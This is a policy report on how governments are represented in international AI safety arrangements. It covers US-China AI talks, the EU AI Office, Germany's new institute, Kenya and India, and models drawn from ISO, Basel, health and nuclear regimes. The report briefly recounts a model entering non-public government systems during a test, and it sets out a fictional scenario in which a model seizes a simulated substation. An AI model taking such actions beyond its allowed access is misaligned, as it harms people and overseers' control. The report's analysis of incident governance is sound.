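After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of the results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua carried China's account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table separates these texts from what officials have said elsewhere, because press reports often combine them.

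| Subject | US text, September | Chinese text, September | Other official statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange "by November 2026" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the same subjects; next exchange "in November 2026" | China's commerce ministry: a first dialogue on AI took place in the September trade talks |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same | Bessent: quick warnings of serious incidents involving either side's models |
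| Testing before release | Not in the passage on AI | Not mentioned | Bessent: part of the agenda he expects |
| Military decisions | Not in the passage on AI | Not mentioned in connection with AI | Bessent, November: humans must be involved. Xi, November: AI must stay under human control |

The Dialogue and the incident channel are the firmest results, since both governments announced them in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. The governments differed, however, on what to call the subject. The White House reported that the two leaders had settled on "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

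The exchange on testing is much less certain. Bessent raised it in a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) reports that he hoped the two countries would build a channel for warnings and compare their norms for testing large models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted the Dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner and called in general terms for more cooperation on technology. China has not publicly accepted the idea, though there is no sign that it objects.

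The statement on military decisions came out of the leaders' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit, and the evidence for it is Bessent's account. He gave two versions in the same CNBC interview: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

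Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, contains neither version. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His wording could cover weapons but does not mention them. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower than Bessent's, but the White House published it as something both sides had affirmed. Until China confirms the new statement, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a private conversation.

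In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese text lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, and neither government has explained how the two would work together if, for example, an AI system caused a military incident.

### Has the SI Dialogue met?

There appears to be no public record of a separate session of the Dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, and five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for November. The month ended without an announcement that the session had taken place.

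Officials could have met privately, or the governments may count something else as the promised exchange. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted that month's trade talks as the first. The presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said it would be a priority. Washington could reasonably claim that this discussion met its deadline, but a few minutes of an hour-long meeting would not be enough to compare testing methods.

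The new Board of Trade, which handles tariff reductions, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. Talks on AI have no comparable public record, though many of the same officials are presumably involved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who would send or receive an alert?

Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The company would have to notice and tell someone in the US government, who would judge how serious the incident was and decide whether to warn Beijing. A Chinese official would then have to decide whether to believe the warning and pass it to someone who could protect the network. Evaluators could help US officials judge the severity of the incident and Chinese officials judge the credibility of the warning.

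Neither government has named the offices at either end of the channel, or said what kinds of incident would require an alert, how soon it would have to be sent, or what the other side should do when it gets one. It is also unclear whether the channel is working yet, since the September texts record only an agreement to establish it.

Some of these points were apparently still open when the summit ended. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side. That person said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. According to the article, they still had to agree on definitions of a "major risk" and of a serious loss of control, and on rules for what to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report.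 The article is a useful guide to Chinese thinking, but it is not an official agenda.

Setting a threshold for giving notice would be hard, as a real case shows. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese service, American officials might consider it a minor incident that the company had already dealt with, while Chinese officials might suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misunderstanding in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, and argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice.

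There is a case for starting the channel before settling these details. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who already know each other could use a basic phone line sensibly, even without a formal threshold. But both governments would have to choose those officials and keep them in place, and neither has yet said who they are.

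No public text gives CAISSI or CnAISDA a place in the channel or the Dialogue. People connected with CnAISDA do take part in the wider debate. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, its best-known advocate, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks. CAISSI's staff may be advising Bessent privately, and it would be odd to plan an exchange on testing without them. For now, though, an evaluator in either country who wanted to discuss a test with a counterpart in the other through the Dialogue would not know whom to contact.

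## How are the European Union, its members and countries without an institute represented?

The United States and China each have one government that can choose a representative, even if several agencies compete for the role. The European Union (EU) has its own institutions in Brussels as well as 27 member governments, and both levels take part in the Network. Kenya is a member of the Network although it has no known institute, while India has an institute but is not a member. Most countries have no institute and are not members.

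### The AI Office and INESIA

After the Seoul summit in May 2024, the EU announced that its new AI Office would fill the role of an institute, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its main job is to enforce the AI Act. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed it that year, it had a unit for AI safety and €46.5 million in set-up funding. The American institute was already treating the Office as a counterpart, and the two held a technical dialogue in July 2024 on labelling AI-generated content. NIST lists the State and Energy Departments as also taking part on the American side, and a weather forecasting centre on the European side.

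The Office now has much stronger powers than the network's other members. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information from developers of the most advanced models, request access to their models for evaluation and require them to reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or ask them to withdraw a model from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Commission prefers to discuss problems with developers first, in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use the formal powers only if these fail.

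The AI Office is an unusual partner for other testers because a bad result there could lead to a fine for the developer, whereas one at UK AISI may cause embarrassment. The Office also has to be careful about what it tells the Network. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but most institutes are not regulators. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking ahead*, found that the mandates of the Office and UK AISI overlap. They thought the two could gain most from working together on standards and international engagement, which require sharing few company secrets.

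France's institute, INESIA, has no comparable powers. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of digital experts. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. LNE (2025) lists INESIA's missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by the time INESIA opened, so France already had plenty of experience. Much of it was with systems for language, images and robotics rather than frontier models.

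France was represented in the Network before it had an institute in its present form. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024) shows that France was at the first meeting in San Francisco, two months before INESIA was created in January 2025. LNE, however, writes that France joined the Network with INESIA's creation.

The network's members have not published a rule on who speaks for Europe if the AI Office and INESIA disagree. The lack of a rule hardly matters for a question such as how many times to repeat a test, since each can give its own technical opinion. It matters more when the question involves EU law.

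### Who speaks for France on EU law?

The answer depends on whether the question is about enforcing the law, changing it, or something that the EU's treaties leave to national governments.

| Question | Who speaks or decides |
|---|---|
| Does a general-purpose model comply with the AI Act? | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Should the EU change the Act? | A French minister, as one of 27 in the Council of the EU; the European Parliament must also agree |
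| How should governments apply the Act consistently? | France's representative on the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and member states |
| Does a model threaten French national security? | The French government |
| How should institutes measure a model's abilities? | INESIA for France and the AI Office for the EU |

French ministries agree on a position on EU legislation through a coordinating office under the prime minister, and a minister then defends it in Brussels. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, presented her programme to French deputies in January 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026). INESIA can give her technical advice, because supporting regulation is one of its missions, but it does not decide the French position.

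The minister's power is also limited, because once the EU has adopted common rules, a member state cannot make international commitments that would affect them. If the American government asked France to exempt a new model from the AI Act's evaluation requirements, neither INESIA nor the minister could agree. The Americans would have to persuade the Commission that the model already complied, or persuade European legislators to change the law.

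The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office handles AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities supervise most other systems. A company would therefore usually deal with the AI Office if it builds a chatbot on its own model, and with a national regulator if it uses another company's model.

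A country can have several AI regulators. In Germany, the federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) coordinates enforcement of the EU AI Act and supervises products that had no regulator before. The financial regulator is still responsible for banks and insurers, and the federal states' media authorities are still responsible for the media.

France and Germany also try to influence the EU's position before it is final. At the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) in July, the two governments reported a joint position on the EU's planned technology sovereignty package. They also called for a review of how the EU organises its external action, including the roles of the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. The review would cover foreign policy in general, so it might eventually affect who speaks for Europe on AI, but neither government mentioned the Network in this context.

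### Germany decides to build its own institute

Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, did not decide to set up an institute until 8 June 2026. The federal cybersecurity office (BSI) had done this kind of work until then, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The issue had gained attention that year because of fears that criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to attack German banks.

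*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the German institute. The government wants it to evaluate the risks and opportunities of advanced models, advise ministers, work with foreign institutes, and pass security findings to businesses and civil society, but it will not regulate. For now it is a "virtual" institution made up of staff and resources from the BSI, which covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which covers safety. The digital ministry confirmed in early August that this arrangement was operating, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

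The German institute's long-term scope is less clear. The Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, while outside proposals also cover biological and chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a paper from Germany's digital industry association, recommended giving the digital ministry a clear lead so that the institute could decide quickly. The government instead had the digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

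The German institute's first phase is in Berlin, close to the ministries, but the government has not said where the larger institute will go in the second phase. Saarland has offered to cover the rent for a time if it goes to Saarbrücken. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament campaigned for Dresden and Darmstadt.

The German institute's legal form is also undecided. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, like the German innovation agency SPRIND. German rules normally bar federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, but a company with its own statute could get an exemption. That would help with recruitment, but parliament would have to pass the statute. Proposals for the institute's annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, similar to the £66 million that UK AISI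 receives.

The hardest choice is what Germany's institute should do with a worrying result. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) calls for a formal route from evaluation to action that specifies which authority can demand a correction and when the EU's AI Office must become involved. Without one, he argues, the institute could do impressive research that changes nothing.

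Pralle and colleagues worry more about discouraging developers from cooperating. A company might refuse to share an unreleased model if it feared that the Bundesnetzagentur would use the results to ask the Commission to act against it. They suggest giving the two regulators only general findings that do not identify a developer.

Both concerns are reasonable, and the AI Office's own powers make them easier to reconcile. The institute could warn the Office about a type of risk without handing over a company's files, and the Office could then request information or access to models itself. This would be too slow if a particular model were about to cause harm, so the institute would need an emergency exception that developers knew about in advance.

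### Will Germany join the Network?

Pralle and colleagues read Germany's joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that the German institute is meant to join the international network of institutes. That is likely, but the published commitments are weaker. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger welcomed a "growing international community of public-sector institutions" without promising to join a particular group. Germany was not on the network's membership list in July 2026, and there is no public record of an application.

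Wildberger also said that the cooperation with Britain reflected Germany's EU membership and the AI Office's powers. This looks meant to reassure Brussels that Germany would not negotiate on matters that belong to the Commission. The agreements with Britain and France are both about sharing good practice in evaluation and exchanging expertise.

Germany takes part in the Network indirectly, through the EU, but wanted its own institute. One reason is that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, whereas a German minister may need to know about a threat to German infrastructure. Pralle and colleagues add that until the institute has built up its staff and methods, Germany will depend heavily on what foreign partners choose to share. If Germany joins in its own right, the EU and its members will have three seats, and Italy or Spain could reasonably ask for a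 fourth.

### Kenya's seat

Kenya has been a member of the network from the start, but the published membership lists do not name the Kenyan office that takes part. ANSA described the founding members as AI safety institutes and "government-mandated offices", and Kenya almost certainly belonged to the second group. Wählisch counts Kenya among the countries with an institute, but he doesn't name one and may have inferred it from Kenya's membership.

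The two offices most likely to represent Kenya are the ministry responsible for information technology, which produced the country's national AI strategy in 2025, and the president's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, who often speaks for Kenya on AI abroad. Either can represent the country politically, but for a test they would have to find specialists elsewhere, for example at a university.

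Kenya's clearest contribution so far is the set of fraud and phishing tasks it provided for the third joint exercise. The contribution was small but hard to replace, because a tester in London can measure how often a model refuses to write a fraudulent message but is less likely to know which messages would fool someone in Nairobi.

Kenya's gains are harder to measure. The finding that judge models were unreliable in Kiswahili is useful to a Kenyan bank or ministry that wants to buy a chatbot, but the institutes published it, so a Tanzanian ministry can use it too. The main advantage of membership is the chance to influence which languages and dangers the institutes test. That requires officials with the time and money to attend meetings, and Kenya seems to have missed the one in Vancouver.

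### India's absence

India announced its institute in January 2025, two months after the Network first met. It uses a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a small central office gives research projects to universities and other partner institutions. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Like China's coalition, the model relies on experts who keep their existing jobs, but in India a ministry openly runs the programme. National guidelines published in November 2025 gave the institute a technical advisory role and left policy coordination to a separate group of senior officials.

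India's technology ministry leads on AI policy and its foreign ministry represents the country at the UN, so the institute is not India's main representative abroad. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in 2025, and India hosted the next one in February 2026. The Network's members had planned to meet at the 2026 summit, although India was not a member.

Neither India nor the Network has published a reason for India's absence. Timing is the simplest explanation, since India had no institute when the Network was founded and the members have not admitted anyone since. But Kenya and Australia joined without an institute. India also did not endorse the Seoul Statement of Intent, but neither did Kenya.

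Another possible reason is that India had different priorities. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that people discussing AI in India focused on health, education and agriculture, while acknowledging that safety mattered. They thought a "second wave" of institutes, with more emphasis on AI's benefits, might appeal to India and developing countries.

This explanation has become weaker as the Network has concentrated on measurement, which is as useful for assessing a medical chatbot as for testing a model's hacking skills. India could also help with Hindi and Telugu, which were among the languages in which the members' judge models did worst.

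### How many institutes are there, and where?

There appears to be no official count of institutes. The table starts from Wählisch's list and adds Germany's institute. It leaves out Kenya's institute, because nobody has identified it, and China's coalition. It may also miss smaller or newer bodies.

| Region | National institutes | Seats in the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3: Britain, France, Germany | 3: Britain, France, the EU |
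| Asia | 4: India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | 3: Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| North America | 2: Canada, the United States | 2: both countries |
| Oceania | 1: Australia | 1: Australia |
| Africa | None identified | 1: Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None identified | None |

If the EU's seat counts for all its members, the Network covers 35 countries. The other 158 UN members have no representative in it. They include India, China, Brazil, Indonesia and every African country except Kenya.

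A government outside the Network can work with individual institutes, as Germany, which has no seat of its own, does. But Germany could offer money and specialists in return. A government without either to offer would probably receive training or advice, which is useful but gives it little say over the tests.

### Does requiring an institute shut out poorer countries?

Kenya joined the Network without an institute, so the formal rules probably do not require one. However, the advice that China reportedly received suggests that there may be an unwritten requirement. Critics argue that requiring an institute would favour rich countries, because institutes cost money and need rare specialists. An unwritten requirement could be worse for a poor country than a written one, because its government could spend scarce money on an institute and, like India, still have no seat.

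The argument is more convincing about what happens after a country joins. With or without an entry requirement, most governments could not afford to match UK AISI's staff and computing, so they would depend on others to run the models, as Kenya does.

Supporters of a small Network reply that poorer countries could take part as observers, through a regional body or through a shared institute. Observer status would be the easiest of these to introduce, and it would let governments see drafts early and point out, for example, that a test does not make sense in their language. But most of the Network's finished work is already public, so observers would gain little unless members had to consider their comments.

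A regional seat can give many countries some representation at once, and the EU shows that it can work. But the EU has a common law on AI, a budget and a permanent staff with the power to question developers. The African Union has none of these for AI, and its members could not easily authorize one office to speak for all of them. A regional seat also may not be enough for some members. Germany already shared the EU's seat, the best-equipped regional seat in the world, and still concluded that it needed testers who would answer to its own government.

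A shared institute would address the cost more directly, because several countries could pay for one team. That team could learn to run the tests itself instead of sending questions to Singapore or London. The countries would still have to agree on where to put the institute, which languages to test first and who would receive a confidential warning. France and Germany, which have far more money and have long cooperated, chose to keep separate institutes and exchange knowledge. Countries that cannot afford their own institutes have a better reason to share one, but they would probably need outside funding at first, and the funder might expect to choose what the institute tests.

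## How do other international bodies settle who represents a country?

The Network has no published rule on which office may represent a country. Older arrangements in standards, measurement, banking, health and nuclear safety do. Their rules differ because the representatives have different jobs. Someone who votes on a technical standard needs expertise and a mandate, while someone who warns neighbouring countries about a reactor accident mainly needs to be reachable.

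### ISO: one member per country

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards on subjects from screw threads to AI management. Under its statutes (ISO, 2018), each country can have only one member, which must be the national body "most broadly representative of standardization" there. The body applies for membership, and ISO's Council decides whether to admit it.

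A private organisation can represent a country in ISO. According to an ISO brochure, many members are public bodies or have a government mandate, while others are private. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit and China's is a government agency, but each has one vote. A member can delegate its rights to another organisation, though it remains responsible to the other members.

A vote at ISO commits a country to very little, because an approved standard is only a recommendation. This probably makes governments more willing to accept a private representative. Countries with less capacity can join in two lower, non-voting categories, much as Adan and colleagues proposed for the Network. ISO has grown from 25 national bodies at its founding conference in 1946 to 173 today.

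The rule gives each country a single position, but people within the country may not agree on it. In 2008 Norway's member voted to make Microsoft's OOXML document format an international standard, although most of its technical committee objected. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned, but the vote stood.

### Metrology: one signature, several laboratories

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards, such as those for mass and voltage. In 1999 they agreed to recognise each other's work, under terms set out in *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (International Bureau of Weights and Measures, 1999). The institutes measure the same quantity and publish how far each result is from a reference value, and with what uncertainty. The AI institutes did something similar when they compared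 scores on maths problems, but they had no reference value, so they could not tell which score was right.

If a country has several metrology institutes, one signs the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA) for all of them. NIST, the parent agency of the American AI institute, is the signatory for the United States. Under BIPM's *Participation in the CIPM MRA* (2024), the current rulebook, the responsible ministry chooses any additional institutes, or the national institute does if the government has authorised it. Two institutes from one country cannot both claim the same measurement. In Argentina, an industrial technology institute signed the arrangement and the atomic energy commission covers ionising radiation, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants*. Ukraine's economy ministry signed the arrangement itself and designated four technical institutes, according to COOMET's *Metre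 Convention and CIPM MRA*.

By signing, the directors commit their institutes to recognise one another's published results. The commitment does not bind their governments or necessarily cover their countries' regulators, although the directors sign with official approval. The arrangement seems to have worked well, and now covers 98 national institutes, 156 additional ones and four international organisations. But measuring a voltage is less politically sensitive than measuring a model's ability to attack a power grid, so AI institutes might find the same rule harder to follow.

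The rulebook also allows for groups of states, so the Caribbean Community can sign as one economy while each of its states names its own institutes. An African seat in the Network could work the same way. However, BIPM warns that institutes with very narrow specialities struggle to take part effectively, so a seat alone might not help a very small team.

### Basel: several seats for one country

The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, lets both a central bank and a separate supervisor represent the same country. Under its charter (Basel Committee, 2018), the Committee recommends new members to the group of central bank governors and heads of supervision that oversees it. Each member organisation appoints its own representative, who should be a senior official with authority to commit that organisation. The Committee decides by consensus, and members promise to apply its standards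 at home by a deadline.

The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. The United States has four seats, for the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The American seats caused trouble during negotiations over Basel II, a revision of the rules on how much capital banks must hold. At a 2003 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The New Basel Accord* (2003), members of Congress complained that the regulators disagreed with each other. Barney Frank, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Federal Reserve was not "empowered to speak for the U.S. government by itself". He and others proposed a committee chaired by the Treasury, whose position would prevail if the regulators could not agree. The Federal Reserve's vice chairman,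 Roger Ferguson, replied that this would weaken American negotiators and leave the agencies no room to work out their differences.

By June 2006 the EU was already implementing Basel II, while American regulators had postponed it by at least a year (Eubanks 2006, *The Basel Accords*). The American agencies settled their main differences in July 2007, according to the Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Reach Agreement on Basel II Implementation*. A later official assessment, quoted by HousingWire, attributed the delay to "considerable and protracted inter-agency disagreement".

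The delay may have had some value. Eubanks cites research suggesting that Basel II could significantly lower the capital required of the largest banks, and a financial crisis soon followed. But foreign regulators still did not know what the United States would do, even after negotiating with four American bodies.

### Health: an office that passes messages

The International Health Regulations are binding rules under which states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Each state names an office as its National Focal Point, which must be reachable at all times. The state must report a possible international emergency through this office within 24 hours of assessing the event. The amended text that WHO (2024) sent to governments keeps these duties.

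Under the International Health Regulations, a country's focal point passes information on but cannot make commitments for the country. Britain's governments chose the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) as the focal point for all British territory, according to UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2013). The agency's communications protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), does not cover the management of cases or events.

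In late 2019, researchers surveyed the world's focal points, and 121 replied. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* reports that most knew how to notify WHO, but that focal points had trouble getting information or cooperation from other ministries. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* adds that many needed other officials' approval and that some offices were not reachable at all times, although the rules require it.

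The public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives (2025) reports that a review after the pandemic asked governments to give focal points enough seniority and authority. Governments responded by adding a second role, a national authority that coordinates how the regulations are carried out at home. Under the amended Article 4, published by the Council of the EU, a state can give both roles to one body or split them between two. The change took effect for most states only in September 2025, so it is too early to tell whether it has helped.

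### Nuclear accidents: a warning and someone to explain it

Governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies when an accident could send enough radioactive material across a border to affect another state's safety. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires the state responsible for the facility to notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith".

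Under the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, each government names its competent authorities and a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. The contact point can send and receive warnings but has no power to negotiate. After the first warning, the state must also supply details such as the likely cause and the weather forecast, and answer questions from affected countries as far as is practicable, so the contact point needs access to experts. The convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

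A list of contacts is of little use if no government admits to an incident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected small amounts of radioactive ruthenium-106. ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by European nuclear regulators, places the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals. A later study pointed to Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant, but the state company Rosatom denied any incident there, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

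A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 without reaching a joint conclusion. The European regulators asked to take measurements on site and got no positive answer. As quoted by Safecast, a radiation-monitoring group, the IAEA said it could not identify a location without "factual reporting from a State". The release may have been too small to reach the threshold at which the convention requires a warning.

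Slovenia had the opposite problem in June 2008, when the Krško nuclear plant had a minor coolant leak. Its regulator apparently used the wrong form and set off the first EU-wide alert from the EU's own warning system, which is separate from the 1986 convention. No radiation had escaped, according to World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy*.

Some governments were also told that the message was an exercise. Nuclear Engineering International's *Krsko coolant concern* attributes this to the European Commission, while Bellona (2008), an environmental group, suggests that the confusion began with Slovenia's warning. Bellona adds that the confusion left Austria, Croatia and Hungary uninformed for some hours. The contacts existed and the messages arrived, but the officials had not practised enough to use them properly.

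### Four design choices

The table compares the choices that governments made in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Seats per country | Holder | Permanent or by subject | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | One | Standards body, public or private | Permanent | Vote on voluntary standards |
| Metrology | One signatory, plus additional institutes | Usually a measurement institute | Permanent signatory; others by subject | Commit institutes to recognise results |
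| Basel | One or more | Central banks and supervisors | Permanent | Commit the holder's own organisation |
| Health | One focal point | Office that the government names | Permanent | Pass messages |
| Nuclear accidents | Named authorities and a contact point | Offices that the government names | Permanent | Send warnings and receive them |

A single seat gives other countries a clear answer but can hide disagreement at home, as in Norway. Several seats allow more of the relevant officials to take part, but they may disagree with each other in the meeting. Either arrangement can work for comparing AI tests, because a country doesn't need a single opinion on every method. A country would have to settle its position before it could promise to hold back a model.

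The more an international body's members commit to, the more their representatives' political rank matters. ISO can accept a private body as a country's representative because its standards are optional, while the Basel Committee expects senior officials because members have to change their rules at home. A body that tests AI could represent a country in setting optional standards, but not in agreeing to change domestic rules.

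The metrology rule seems the most useful for dividing technical work by subject. For example, the American AI institute could sign for the United States and leave nuclear tests to the Energy Department's nuclear agency. The US government would have to tell its partners which office covers which tests.

### Four models for AI

The simplest model is a single focal point for AI in each country. It would cost little and would suit countries without an institute, such as Kenya, because a ministry could do the job. The health survey suggests that the focal point would need the right to get information from other ministries and to send urgent warnings without waiting for their approval.

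Governments could instead keep **separate technical and political channels**, with institutes discussing tests and diplomats or ministers making commitments. The Network and the US-China talks already work much like this. The separation protects technical cooperation from some political disputes, but the September request about British testers showed that this protection is limited. Diplomats or ministers may also agree to something that nobody can measure.

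**A mixed delegation under a lead agency** could prevent that by putting testers and negotiators on the same team. It best suits an agreement on thresholds, as long as the lead agency can settle disputes within its own government. Frank tried to create this power by proposing that the Treasury break ties among the bank regulators.

A country can also rely on **a coalition of institutions**, as China does with CnAISDA. A coalition gives outsiders access to many experts, but outsiders may not know which member can make promises for the country. The metrology rule could help here too, because a Chinese ministry could sign and then designate the Shanghai AI Laboratory for one kind of test and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, for another.

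### The Asia Society's layered arrangement

The Asia Society expects the United States and China to settle on a less tidy arrangement than any of these models. It thinks they could build technical channels between expert bodies over at least one or two years, with political oversight by security and diplomatic institutions. Limited confidence-building measures would start with risks that both governments already recognise, above all cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. In the most optimistic case, the measures would later cover AI systems that improve themselves or escape human control.

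This is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. One advantage is that the two countries could begin before settling everything. Testers could agree on how to measure how much a model helps with a biological attack while political officials were still deciding what to do about a high score.

The layers would be harder to connect. The American institute is an agency and CnAISDA is a network, so they are not natural counterparts. The Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members. It would also like a White House AI official to be the American focal point, able to draw on expertise across the government.

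Even an exchange between experts could become political. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, but officials in Washington can easily see that argument as pressure to hand over American technology. Starting with shared definitions and invented test cases would avoid some of this problem, because neither side would have to give the other access to its models.

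### Illustration: the first 24 hours of an incident

This incident is fictional, and its times are rough guesses. UK AISI is testing a model that an American company released a week earlier. At 9 a.m. on a winter day in London, the model takes control of a simulated electricity substation and cuts the power. Grid operators in Germany, Kenya and China use the same type of controller.

| Hour | What happens | Who must be told | Who may speak |
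|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model succeeds once | The institute's test team | Nobody outside the institute yet |
| 3 | It succeeds in four of five more attempts, and the testers rule out faulty equipment | The institute's director, Britain's cyber agency and the developer | The director, about the test result |
| 6 | The developer reproduces the result | The controller's manufacturer, British ministers and the US government | The cyber agency to the manufacturer; ministers to Washington |
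| 10 | British officials write a warning that leaves out the method of attack | Germany, Kenya and China | An office with permission to speak for Britain |
| 14 | The three governments ask which controllers are at risk and whether to disconnect them | Their grid operators | British experts on the facts; each government to its own operators |
| 24 | The developer restricts the model | Its customers and the public | The developer about the model; ministers for Britain |

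"Must" in the table means necessary to prevent harm. No AI treaty comparable to the 1986 nuclear convention requires Britain to warn the others. If the company had published the model's weights, it could not take back copies people had already downloaded, so the warnings would matter even more.

Single focal points would help most at hour 10, because Britain would know whom to call in all three countries. But if the British officer needed a minister's approval, the warning could be delayed until the next morning. At hour 14 the officer would also have to find a tester, because the grid engineers' questions would be too technical for the officer to answer.

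If technical and political channels were separate, UK AISI could call Germany's new institute at hour 3 and give it a seven-hour head start. The German testers could begin checking controllers, but they could not order a grid operator to disconnect one. Kenya has no known institute to call. Germany might also receive conflicting messages through the two channels. If the testers mentioned a simulation while a minister spoke of an emergency, German officials might wonder, as Slovenia's neighbours did, whether the danger was real.

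A mixed delegation would probably be too slow on the first day unless it already existed as a crisis team. At hour 6, the cyber agency might want to tell only the manufacturer, while diplomats want to warn Beijing. Without a lead agency that could overrule them, the warning would not go out by hour 10. The delegation would be more useful later in the week, when governments wanted to negotiate whether the model should return to the market.

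A coalition would be the weakest first contact. Hour 10 would be 3 a.m. in Beijing, and CnAISDA has no known duty office. Someone would have to find the message, pass it to a member that could assess it, and persuade a ministry to act. By hour 14, though, the coalition could be valuable if several of its laboratories were checking different controllers.

A layered arrangement could let testers call each other quickly while political officials keep authority over the warning. The Asia Society's outline doesn't specify a contact point that is always available, so governments would need to add one. The planned US-China incident channel could provide one for those two countries once they name the offices at either end.

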